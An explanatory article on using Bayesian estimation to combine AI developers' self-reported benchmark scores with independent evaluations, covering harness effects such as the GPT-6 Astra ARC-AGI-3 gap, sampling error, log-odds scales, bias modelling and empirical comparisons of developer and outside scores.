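# Combining biased self-reported capability scores with independent tests in Bayesian estimation

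## What do a developer's score and an independent test measure?

A benchmark is a set of tasks for AI models, with a rule for scoring the results. When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a model, it publishes the model's scores on a range of benchmarks. Outside organisations run some of the same benchmarks, and their scores often differ from the company's. Bayesian statistics, which expresses uncertain beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in, lets a reader use both sets of scores while stating in numbers how far each may be off, and in which direction. Using only the outside tests would discard a lot of data, because outsiders cannot afford to test everything, and averaging the two sets would treat a company's account of its own product as a neutral measurement.

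Suppose a bathroom scale reads about 2 kg heavy, and repeated weighings of the same person scatter by half a kilogram around their average. The constant part of the error is the bias. The scatter is random error, and its average squared size is the error variance. Averaging ten weighings reduces the random error but not the bias. The scale is still useful because its owner can subtract 2 kg. If the owner knows the offset only roughly, say 2 kg give or take 1, the corrected weight has that uncertainty too, and repeated weighings don't remove it.

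An AI model's true capability, θ, takes the place of the person's weight, and nobody observes it directly. A self-report, s, is a score that a developer publishes for its own model. An independent test, y, is a score from an evaluator who does not work for the developer and chose the test without the developer's input. The bias, b, is the systematic difference between the self-report and θ. Its expected size is β (2 kg for the scale), and the uncertainty about it is τ (1 kg). The error variance is σ² for the independent test and ω² for the self-report.

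The prior is the probability distribution that describes the owner's belief about their weight before stepping on the scale, perhaps 70 kg give or take 3. The scale then reads 75. The likelihood is the probability of that reading for each possible true weight, and it peaks at 73 because the scale reads 2 kg too high on average. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood at every possible weight and rescales the products so that they add up to one. The result is the posterior, the owner's belief after the reading. It centres between 70 and 73, much closer to 73, because the scale, though biased, is more precise than the owner's guess.

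### GPT-6 Astra and its two scores

Unlike a person's true weight, an AI model's true capability depends on the question being asked, partly because a model can only be tested with a harness, meaning the software, prompts, tools and compute budget around it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, measured the effect of the harness software on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Changing that software alone moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%.

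A far larger gap appeared in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model must work out the rules and the goal by playing. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, published two best scores for the same model on the same set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

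The lower figure comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models. The model keeps the notes it wrote from one move to the next. The higher figure comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which turns on OpenAI's features for managing long tasks. These features carry the model's hidden reasoning over between requests and condense long conversations so that earlier work stays usable. They affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% under the adapter, 34 points above its best result under the Standard harness.

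OpenAI had argued for such settings before Astra came out. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders reported that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. With both settings changed to match those OpenAI uses in its own products, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet replied that harnesses with built-in knowledge of the benchmark are off limits, while general settings open to every customer are fair. Astra's 99.9% is therefore a real result, which ARC Prize also obtained, but it measures something different from the 62.7%.

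At least three quantities could stand behind the phrase "Astra's capability":

| Quantity | What it answers | Evidence for Astra | OpenAI's 99.9% compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard-harness score | How does the released model do under the same plain conditions as its rivals? | 62.7% | 37.2 points too high |
| Best-effort score | How well can the model do with the best tools, settings and budget? | At least 99.9% | No visible gap |
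| General capability | How does the model do across many kinds of task? | 61.2 on a general index; 60.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol | No gap in points, since the scales differ |

The size of a bias can be estimated only after θ is defined for a specific version of the model and set of test conditions. If θ is the score under the Standard harness, the 37-point gap is a bias in OpenAI's number. If θ is the best-effort score, OpenAI's number is about right and the Standard harness has a 37-point bias in the other direction. Knowing that a test is independent is not enough to tell which score is biased.

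Which test set-up to use depends on what the reader wants to know. Epoch AI considers a standardised set-up usually enough for comparing models, but holds that finding the most that models can do requires testing the leading commercial products. The choice of set-up can reverse a ranking. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the Standard harness with 81.2%.

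Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. OpenAI's launch table sets Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW traced the 7.8% to the Standard harness in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large advance, but a good part of the advertised advance came from the harness.

The ARC-AGI-3 score is an even less direct measure of general capability. The index in the table, which the independent tester Artificial Analysis computes by combining many tests, barely changed between the two models. Anyone who read the ARC-AGI-3 score as a measure of general capability would have expected a large rise. A different choice of tests and weights could show a larger gain, since OpenAI reports a rise from 22.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science.

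Even when the harness is fixed, a developer can choose which score to report. OpenAI states that its published scores are the maximum at any effort level. ARC Prize's six adapter runs, one per effort level, average 98.3% and range from 96.7% to 99.9%, with the highest score at "high" effort. An early draft of the announcement gave 98.6%, ARC Prize's figure for "max" effort, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, which cites Fortune for the draft.

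### The sampling error of a percentage

Part of the error in any score comes simply from the limited number of questions. Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, and each answer counts as 1 or 0. The average of one such result is p. Its variance, the average squared distance from p, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The variances of independent results add, so the number of correct answers out of n has variance np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get a percentage divides the variance by n². The standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and p, is the square root of what remains:

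standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

GPQA Diamond, a widely used test of graduate-level science, has 198 questions. For a model that gets 85% right, the formula gives a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198) = 0.025, or about 2.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 80% to 90%. Many differences that seem noteworthy fall within that interval. When Epoch AI ran one open model on GPQA Diamond with various prompts and sampling settings, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

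Whether the simple formula is right depends on what p means. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. They are too wide because, on a fixed set of questions, the score can change only if the model answers inconsistently from one attempt to the next. If a model always solves 80% of the 198 questions, never solves 10%, and solves the remaining 10% half the time, it averages 85%, but its score on a rerun typically moves by only 1.1 points. The other source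 of error, which questions the benchmark's makers happened to write, is the same in every rerun, and it is the same for the developer and the outside tester if both use the same questions.

The formula does not apply to ARC-AGI-3, because the score is not a share of correct answers. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is the ratio of human actions to model actions, squared and capped at 1, and later levels count for more. A model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1% for that level. Repeated runs would show how much the score varies, but ARC Prize uses a single run. Still, chance is a poor explanation for the gap between Astra's two scores, because all six adapter runs scored at least 34 points above all six standard runs.

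Adding questions to a test reduces only sampling error. A harness that deletes the model's reasoning lowers the score by the same amount on average, whether the test has 200 questions or 20,000.

### Why a score of 99% says little

Percentage points are a poor unit for measuring bias near 0% or 100%. An upward bias of 5 points makes sense for a model at 60% but is impossible for one at 97%, because scores can't exceed 100%. A normal distribution, the bell curve that most simple Bayesian formulas assume, will put some of its probability above that limit. The same gain in points can also remove very different shares of a model's errors. Going from 50% to 51% removes one error in fifty, while going from 98% to 99% removes half of them.

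The usual remedy is to convert a score p to its log-odds, ln( p / (1 − p) ), the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. A score of 50% becomes 0, and the scale runs without limit in both directions. A constant bias now makes sense everywhere: an upward bias of 0.4 turns 50% into 60%, and 95% into 96.6%. The standard error changes as well, to approximately 1 / √( np(1 − p) ). With 198 questions:

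| Score | Standard error in points | Log-odds | Standard error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 85% | 2.5 | 1.73 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 2.94 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.7 | 4.60 | 0.71 |

The two error columns move in opposite directions, so of the four scores, 99% has the smallest error in percentage points but the largest in log-odds. A score of exactly 100%, which OpenAI reports for Astra on the hacking test ExploitBench, has infinite log-odds. Statisticians commonly avoid this by adding half a success and half a failure to the counts.

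Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, explains why log-odds are the natural scale. Its basic formula makes the chance of success depend on capability minus difficulty:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d))).

Here d is the difficulty, the level of θ at which a model succeeds half the time, and a is the slope, which sets how sharply success rises around that level. The log-odds of success are then a(θ − d), a straight line in θ. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted this formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, treating each benchmark as a single item. This put all the models on one scale of general capability. The paper notes that with only one benchmark, capability on this scale is the log-odds of the score. It also acknowledges that one number cannot capture everything. For example, several Claude models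 did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

The formula also shows why models are hard to compare on a saturated benchmark, where they get nearly everything right. Take two models with θ = 4 and θ = 5, and a slope of a = 1. On an easy benchmark with d = 0, they score 98.2% and 99.3%. With 198 questions, the standard error is nearly a full point, so the two scores are hard to distinguish. On a hard benchmark with d = 4, they score 50% and 73%, and the difference is easy to detect. The precision (one divided by the variance) with which n questions measure θ is na²p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 50% and falls towards zero at both ends. A benchmark on which a model scores 99.9% needs about 250 times as many questions to measure θ as precisely as one on which it scores 50%. Flawed questions add to the problem because they can keep even a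 perfect model below 100%.

OpenAI's launch table contains both kinds of benchmark. Six models from three companies score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a spread of about two standard errors. The same six range from 19.1% to 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. In ARC Prize's *Results*, ten models all score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but range from 89.2% to 95.8% on its successor, ARC-AGI-2.

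## How does a biased report change the estimate of a model's capability?

Suppose a developer publishes a score of 76% for its new model on a benchmark. An outside evaluator runs the same benchmark on the same version of the model and gets 70%. A reader wants to know θ, here the share of tasks of this kind that the model solves in the evaluator's harness. Both scores are in the middle of the scale, where percentage points and normal distributions work reasonably well.

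Before seeing either score, the reader expected about 60%, based on similar models, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and a normal distribution has about two thirds of its probability within one standard deviation of the mean. The independent test has about 230 questions, which gives its score a standard error of 3 points. The developer ran about 525 questions, so its score has a standard error of 2 points. The reader thinks this developer's scores run about 5 points high, and would give two-to-one odds that the bias is between 1 and 9 points.

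| | Value | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for θ | 60 | SD 10 |
| Independent test, y | 70 | σ = 3 |
| Self-report, s | 76 | ω = 2 |
| Bias, b | β = 5 | τ = 4 |

### Combining the prior with the test

The model for the test is y = θ + error, where the error is normal with mean zero and variance σ². A normal curve with variance v has a height proportional to exp(−d²/2v) at distance d from its centre. Call the prior mean m and the prior variance v. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

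posterior ∝ exp( −(θ − m)²/2v − (y − θ)²/2σ² ).

The exponent is a quadratic in θ, so the posterior is another normal curve. The terms in θ² have the coefficient 1/v + 1/σ², apart from a factor of −½, and that sum is the posterior's precision. In other words, precisions add. Completing the square gives the mean, which is an average of m and y weighted by their precisions:

mean = (m/v + y/σ²) / (1/v + 1/σ²).

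In the example, the precision is 1/100 + 1/9 = 0.121, so the SD is 1/√0.121 = 2.9. The mean is (60 × 0.01 + 70 × 0.111) / 0.121 = 69.2, so the test moves the reader's estimate almost all the way from 60 to 70.

### Adding the self-report

The self-report has an extra term, s = θ + b + error, where the error has variance ω² and b is normal with mean β and variance τ². Subtracting β from both sides gives

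s − β = θ + (b − β) + error.

The last two terms both average zero. If they are independent, their variances add up to τ² + ω². The corrected self-report therefore works like another independent test, with a score of 76 − 5 = 71 and a variance of 16 + 4 = 20. Its standard error is 4.5 points, more than twice the 2 points calculated from the number of questions alone.

| Evidence | Value | Variance | Precision | Share of the weight |
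|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 60 | 100 | 0.010 | 6% |
| Independent test | 70 | 9 | 0.111 | 65% |
| Self-report minus 5 | 71 | 20 | 0.050 | 29% |

The precisions add up to 0.171, so the posterior SD is 2.4. The weighted average is 69.7. The self-reported score was 6 points above the independent test but raised the estimate by only half a point, mainly because the reader expected most of that gap. It still reduced the SD from 2.9 to 2.4. This reduction depends on the two scores having independent errors, which they would not have if, for example, both were graded with the same faulty answer key.

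Taking the self-report at face value means setting both β and τ to zero. Its precision then jumps to 1/4, more than double that of the independent test:

| Treatment of the self-report | Estimate of θ | SD |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 69.2 | 2.9 |
| Subtract 5, allow for uncertainty about the bias | 69.7 | 2.4 |
| Subtract 5, treat the bias as known exactly | 70.4 | 1.6 |
| Take it at face value | 73.8 | 1.6 |

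The face-value estimate is 4 points too high by the reader's own assumptions, and it has the smallest SD in the table. Its 95% interval runs from 70.6 to 77.0, but under the full model the probability that θ lies in that interval is only 36%. If a buyer needs a model whose true score is above 75, the face-value calculation gives a 23% chance that this one qualifies, and the full model gives 1.4%.

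Only subtracting 5 corrects the estimate but leaves its interval too narrow. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) makes the same point about flawed medical studies. Correcting for a bias shifts a study's estimate, and must also widen its interval if the size of the bias is unknown.

### A ceiling on what a self-report is worth

The precision of the self-report is 1/(τ² + ω²). Running more questions shrinks ω² but not τ², so the precision can't exceed 1/τ², or 1/16 in the example. An independent test with that precision would have a standard error of 4 points. For a model that gets 70% right, the sampling formula gives 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.04² ≈ 131 questions. This developer's score therefore can't provide more information about θ than an independent test of about 130 questions, however many questions the developer runs.

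If the developer ran n questions and the ceiling is N, the self-report provides as much information as 1/(1/n + 1/N) independent questions.

| Questions the developer ran | ω | Worth in independent questions | Posterior SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 57 | 2.60 |
| 525 | 2.0 | 105 | 2.42 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 123 | 2.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 130 | 2.34 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 131 | 2.33 |

The first hundred questions in a self-report are worth more than 50 independent questions, and all those after the first two thousand together add the equivalent of about eight. Knowing the bias better helps far more than adding questions. If the reader could reduce τ from 4 to 2, the 525-question self-report would be worth about 260 independent questions, and the posterior SD would fall to 2.0.

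Turner and colleagues use a similar conversion for medical trials of rare outcomes, where precision depends on the number of events, such as deaths, rather than the number of patients. In a trial with 10 events in each arm, the effective number falls to 9.5 if the bias is slightly uncertain, to 6.1 if it could plausibly change the measured risk by 30% in either direction, and to 2.9 if it could halve or double the risk. This uncertainty adds the same variance to a large trial as to a small one, so precise studies lose the largest share of their weight. The largest study that Turner and colleagues examined lost about three quarters of its effective events.

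Publishing more scores raises the ceiling only if the biases differ from score to score. Suppose the developer publishes four scores for the same θ, each from 525 questions. If the four biases are independent, the variance of the average score is 20/4 = 5, and the set is as informative as an independent test of 420 questions. If all four scores share a single bias, the variance is 16 + 4/4 = 17, and the set is equivalent to only 124 questions, slightly more than the 105 for one score alone.

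In *Models for potentially biased evidence in meta‐analysis using empirically based priors*, Welton, Ades and colleagues (2009) derived such limits for clinical trials with a high risk of bias. They concluded that including these trials probably adds little precision, "however numerous or large their size", unless evidence from sounder trials is scarce. This exception matters for AI models because many published scores have no matching independent test. In the running example, the self-report reduces the SD from 2.9 to 2.4 when the reader also has the independent test, and from 10 to 4.1 when the reader has only the self-report.

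### Why one self-report cannot reveal its own bias

A self-reported score of 76 fits equally well with a true capability of 71 and a bias of 5, a capability of 76 and no bias, or a capability of 60 and a bias of 16, because the likelihood depends only on the sum of the capability θ and the bias b. Using more questions makes the estimate of the sum more precise but doesn't separate θ from b, which statisticians therefore call non-identifiable. *Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, Kenna and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in panels that grade exams or grant proposals. Adding any constant to every item's true value and subtracting it from every assessor's bias leaves the predicted scores unchanged.

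The division has to come from somewhere else, either the priors or the independent test. Before seeing the self-report, the reader expected it to be 69.2 + 5 = 74.2. The actual score was 1.8 points higher. The model might be better than the test suggested, the bias might be larger than 5, or the developer's run might have been lucky. Bayes' rule divides the surplus among these explanations in proportion to their variances:

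| Explanation | Variance | Share of the surplus | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher capability | 8.3 | 0.5 points | θ = 69.7 |
| Larger bias | 16 | 1.0 points | b = 6.0 |
| Random error | 4 | 0.3 points | |

The same calculation therefore updates the estimate of the bias, b. Its SD falls from 4 to 2.6, since its new variance is 16 − 16²/28.3 = 6.9, where 28.3 is the sum of the three variances. After the update, capability and bias have a correlation of −0.73, so if later tests show that the model is better than 69.7, the estimate of the bias should fall.

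Without the independent test, the reader would have expected a self-report of 60 + 5 = 65, and the surplus would be 11 points. The variance of capability would then be 100, so the reader would attribute 9.2 of those points to capability and estimate θ at 69.2. The estimated bias would rise to 6.5, but its SD would fall only from 4 to 3.7. The reader would learn almost nothing about the bias and would rely heavily on the prior for it. Someone who started with β = 0 and the same τ would estimate θ at 73.3, a difference of 4.2 points. With the test, the same difference in β changes the estimate by only 1.5 points.

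Using the updated bias of 6.0, with its smaller SD of 2.6, to correct the same self-report again would count the evidence twice. It would give an estimate of 69.5 with an SD of 2.2, which is too small an SD. The updated bias can help correct the developer's next score, to the extent that the bias carries over from one model to the next. To avoid the same double counting, Turner and colleagues warn people who assess the bias of a medical study not to base their judgement on the size of its result.

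This analysis assumes that the independent test is unbiased. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because scores alone can't show what level counts as zero bias. MacKay and colleagues' basic method assumes that the assessors' biases average zero. That may be reasonable for a panel of strict and lenient examiners, but it would be a poor choice for AI developers, who all gain from high scores. Any overstatement they shared would be counted as capability. Using the evaluator's test as the reference avoids this problem, but any error in the test then affects the estimate. If a flaw in the evaluator's set-up lowered the model's score by 2 points, the posterior mean would be 1.3 points too low.

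Another weakness of the normal model is that a score far outside the expected range doesn't make the estimate less certain. If the developer had reported 90, about three SDs above expectation, the formula would have raised the estimate of θ to 73.8 and left its SD at 2.4. In *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions*, Lindley (1983) preferred t-distributions, whose heavier tails give extreme values more probability.

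### When the bias depends on capability

A constant bias shifts all of a developer's scores by the same amount on average. A more flexible model lets the self-report follow a line with slope κ:

s = β + κθ + error,

where the error has variance τ² + ω², as before. β is now the intercept of the line, and the expected bias at capability θ is β + (κ − 1)θ. Setting κ = 1 recovers the constant bias. With κ below 1 the bias shrinks as models improve, and with κ above 1 it grows.

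To correct the score, the reader subtracts β and divides by κ. This also divides the error by κ, so the corrected score has variance (τ² + ω²)/κ² and precision κ²/(τ² + ω²). If κ is near zero, strong and weak models would get nearly the same score, so the self-report would provide almost no information about capability. The ceiling on precision changes from 1/τ² to κ²/τ². In the running example, the new ceiling is equivalent to 84 independent questions if κ is 0.8, and 189 if κ is 1.2.

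Each line in the following table has an expected bias of 5 points at θ = 70:

| κ | β | Expected bias at θ = 60 | Expected bias at θ = 80 | Posterior for θ when s = 76 | Corrected score when s = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19 | 7 | 3 | 69.6, SD 2.6 | 88.8 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 69.7, SD 2.4 | 85.0 |
| 1.2 | −9 | 3 | 7 | 69.8, SD 2.3 | 82.5 |

The slope hardly matters for the example model, because the independent test places θ near 70, where the lines cross. It matters a great deal for a stronger model that has only a self-report: if the report is 90, θ could be anywhere from 82.5 to 88.8, depending on the slope. Applying a bias learned from average models to the best ones is therefore an extrapolation, and its slope may be a guess.

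Scores can't exceed 100%, which is one good reason to expect κ below 1 in the upper half of the scale. Working in log-odds removes some of the bias's dependence on capability, but the bias could still grow with θ if a developer tuned its prompts mainly for its strongest models.

Human experts show the same pattern. *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models* (Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi, 2020) used an experiment in which six fisheries experts estimated the sizes of several fish stocks as fractions of their unfished sizes. The experimenters knew the correct values. The experts tended to overestimate depleted stocks and underestimate healthy ones, which corresponds to κ below 1. The paper models the bias as a flexible curve instead of a line and estimates the curve from the known cases. The corrected estimates were better than the experts' original ones.

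Miccheli, Leban and colleagues (2022), in *A Bayesian Approach to Translators' Reliability Assessment*, compared models of constant and proportional reviewer bias using more than 74,000 reviews of translations. The simpler model adds a fixed offset for each reviewer to a translation's true error rate, so it can predict negative numbers of errors. The other model multiplies the error rate by a factor for each reviewer and treats error-free translations separately. It matched the data better for most languages, although the additive model did better for some. Each translation had only one review, but the models could estimate reviewers' biases because the reviewers handled many translations.

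The slope κ is as hard to identify as the bias β. A single self-report can't separate β, κ and the model's capability θ. Adding one independent test of the same model fixes roughly one point on the line relating self-reports to capability, so estimating the slope takes pairs of self-reports and independent tests from models of different capability. Uncertainty about κ adds more variance the further a model's capability is from that of the models already compared. If the expected bias at θ = 70 is well established but κ has an SD of 0.1, uncertainty about the slope alone contributes an SD of 2 points for a model at θ = 90.

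### Where the method comes from

In 1940, the statistician Ronald Fisher used the additive model for crop trials in which not every treatment could be grown on every block of land. In this model, each measurement is the sum of the treatment's value, an offset for the block, and random error. MacKay and colleagues apply the same equation to assessors. In their simulation of 15 assessors and 3,000 items, plain averaging needed more than six assessors per item to bring the typical error down to 6 points, while Fisher's method needed two or three.

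The result was less clear on real data from a university's competition for research grants, in which 11 assessors graded 43 proposals, two assessors to each. Fisher's method estimated a 35-point gap between the most generous and the harshest assessor, and correcting for this would have replaced four of the ten winners. But a Bayesian comparison of the models found no clear evidence favoring the correction over plain averaging. Two grades per proposal were too few to tell a harsh assessor from one who happened to get weak proposals.

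Decision theorists separately developed the idea of treating someone's stated opinion as data with its own errors. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) describes a hypothetical weather forecaster who announces a two-thirds chance of rain on days when it rains half the time. The forecasts are miscalibrated but still useful to anyone who knows to read two thirds as one half. In what Lindley and colleagues call the external approach, an outside observer uses such statements to update their own probabilities, as a reader can do with a developer's reported score.

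Medical statisticians have used the additive model to combine studies of uneven quality. According to *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* (2025), Spiegelhalter and Best's 2003 version gave each type of study a quality weight: 1 for randomised trials, 0.5 for studies based on patient registries and 0.2 for series of individual cases. Turner and colleagues define such a weight as the share of a study's own variance that is not due to bias. For the self-report in the running example, that share is ω²/(τ² + ω²) = 4/20 = 0.2.

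Turner and colleagues also divide bias into an internal part, from flaws in how a study was carried out, and an external part, from differences between the question it addressed and the question of interest. For a self-report, the developer's choice of its best run would be an internal bias, and its use of a different harness would be an external one. If the reader expects a bias of 2 points from the choice of run (SD 2.4) and 3 from the harness (SD 3.2), the expected total is β = 5. If the two parts are independent, their variances add up to 5.76 + 10.24 = 16, so τ = 4. The parts are correlated if developers that choose their best runs also tend to use the most favourable harnesses, and a correlation of 0.5 would raise τ to 4.9.

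To test the method, Turner and colleagues reanalysed eight studies of an injection that stops some pregnant women from developing antibodies dangerous to later babies. Four assessors, who were the paper's own authors, judged every study and gave a range for each bias, with odds of two to one that the truth lay inside it. Before the correction, the injection appeared to cut the odds of developing the antibodies to 0.28 of their usual level, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.46. After it, the figure was 0.25, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.56. The estimate barely moved and still showed a clear benefit, but its variance nearly tripled. *Evidence synthesis and decision modelling to support complex decisions*, an analysis of whether to stockpile antiviral drugs for a flu pandemic, later used the method to correct the evidence from hospitals, based on the judgements of five reviewers.

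Welton and colleagues instead estimated β and τ from data, by comparing sound and flawed trials in collections of earlier research. In their example, using single best estimates of these values worked about as well as carrying their full uncertainty through the calculation. Rhodes, Savović and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* that data from past trials are useful only if the new trial's bias resembles theirs, and that experts find it hard to quantify a bias from a description of the trial alone. They derived bias distributions from 866 past trials and combined them with the opinions of 12 assessors. On average, the opinions that assessors formed without seeing the past data were the most uncertain. Three ways of combining opinion with data gave similar answers in the two sets of trials the team examined. For AI models, the equivalent of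 the past trials is a collection of paired scores, one from the developer and one from an outside evaluator, for the same model on the same benchmark.

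## How far do developers' scores differ from independent ones?

The most direct evidence on developers' bias comes from matched pairs of a developer's score and an independent one. If the outside test is unbiased, the gap in a pair is

s − y = b + (random error in the report) − (random error in the test).

Averaging the gaps over many pairs removes most of the random error and leaves an estimate of β. The spread of the gaps, minus the part due to random error, gives an estimate of τ. Two collections of pairs give very different estimates.

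### Eight developers on one science test

Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared its own GPQA Diamond score with the developer's.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
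| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch AI tested each gap separately and found none that was statistically significant. It concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

Eight non-significant tests are weak evidence of zero bias, because each test could only detect a large bias. With a standard error of 2.7 points, a gap has to exceed 5.3 points to be significant. If every developer overstated its score by 2 points, all eight tests would still be non-significant about 35% of the time.

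Averaging the eight gaps gives a more precise estimate of the bias, +0.66 points. Its standard error is the square root of the summed squared errors, divided by eight: √58.5 / 8 = 0.96. The 95% interval runs from −1.2 to +2.5 points, which is consistent with an average bias of zero or 2 points on this benchmark, but not with a 5-point bias like the one in the running example. Mistral had published no GPQA score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company endorsed. Without that pair, the mean rises to 1.1 points and the interval becomes −0.9 to 3.1.

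The gaps also have a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, compared with the 2.7 or so expected from Epoch AI's standard errors. This is probably because those standard errors include chance variation in which questions are on the test, which cancels out of the gap when both sides use the same questions. With only eight pairs, though, the true standard deviation could be as large as 3.3 points.

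GPQA Diamond is also one of the easier benchmarks to reproduce, since the model only has to answer fixed multiple-choice questions.

### 194 pairs on 15 benchmarks

A broader comparison, *Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026), found a much larger bias, with developers' scores averaging 5.0 points higher than independent ones. It was a project for the AI safety fellowship SPAR, whose results page gives a 95% interval of 3.5 to 6.6 points, from 194 pairs of scores on 15 benchmarks.

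SPAR's *How We Built This* describes how Donahue matched scores from different sources. The data included 5,031 scores from Artificial Analysis, 2,315 from LLM Stats, which gathers scores from developers' announcements, and 353 from Epoch AI's database. Sources often name the same model differently, so a language model grouped the names, first by company and then by model, and gave each match a confidence between 0 and 1. Matches below 0.85 went through three more passes with increasing randomness, and the pipeline accepted those on which all three passes agreed. Benchmark names went through the same process. Each resulting pair of scores then had to pass checks on the model, the benchmark and the test set-up.

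The check on the set-up is probably the weakest. Where a source gave no details, a language model had to judge whether the two set-ups were comparable, and developers seldom give details. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined 180 other pairs with both a developer's score and an outsider's. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat a test, such as the maximum length of an answer. Some of the 5 points may therefore come from differences in set-up that Donahue's pipeline couldn't detect.

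Donahue acknowledges that using only one language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to verify matches could introduce a systematic error, and that the models with both developer-reported and independent scores may be unrepresentative. An audit of the project's method found 27 problems. The serious ones include a bias towards reasoning versions of models, rough rules for converting scores to a common scale, and arbitrary cut-offs for outliers.

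The project's pages also give different p-values for the difference in bias between US and Chinese developers, 0.29 on SPAR's results page and 0.13 in Donahue's description of the project. Neither is significant, so the data show no clear difference, though they don't show that the biases are equal.

In the example of a matched pair on SPAR's methods page, the Chinese model MiMo-V2-Flash scored 83.7% on GPQA Diamond according to its developer and 83.5% according to Artificial Analysis. The page calls this 0.2-point gap typical of the mean bias, but the mean bias is 25 times larger. Since the distribution of gaps has a long tail on the high side, many pairs may well have tiny gaps while a few large ones pull up the mean. Epoch AI also found small gaps on GPQA Diamond.

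The interval around the mean gap is about 3 points wide, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.78. If the 194 pairs were independent, the standard deviation of the gaps would be 0.78 × √194 ≈ 11 points. Random error explains little of this spread, since subtracting the variance from the running example's 3-point and 2-point errors leaves √(10.8² − 9 − 4) ≈ 10 points for τ. This estimate is rough because pairs that share a model, developer or benchmark are not independent.

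### A bias of 5 points, give or take 10

The running example assumed β = 5 and τ = 4. Donahue's mean matches that β, but the spread is two and a half times as large. The GPQA pairs suggest β = 0.7 and a τ of about 2, which covers both the scatter of the gaps and the uncertainty about their mean. Applying each set of values to the same scores, 76% from the developer and 70% from the evaluator, gives:

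| Basis for the bias | β | τ | Worth of the self-report in independent questions | Estimate with the independent test | Estimate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA pairs | 0.7 | 2 | 260 | 72.3, SD 2.0 | 74.2, SD 2.7 |
| Running example | 5 | 4 | 105 | 69.7, SD 2.4 | 69.2, SD 4.1 |
| Donahue's pairs | 5 | 10 | 20 | 69.3, SD 2.8 | 65.4, SD 7.1 |

With τ = 10, the developer's 525 questions provide about as much information as 20 independent ones. Adding the self-report to the independent test reduces the SD only from 2.9 to 2.8. Without the independent test, a reader should give the self-report about as much weight as the prior.

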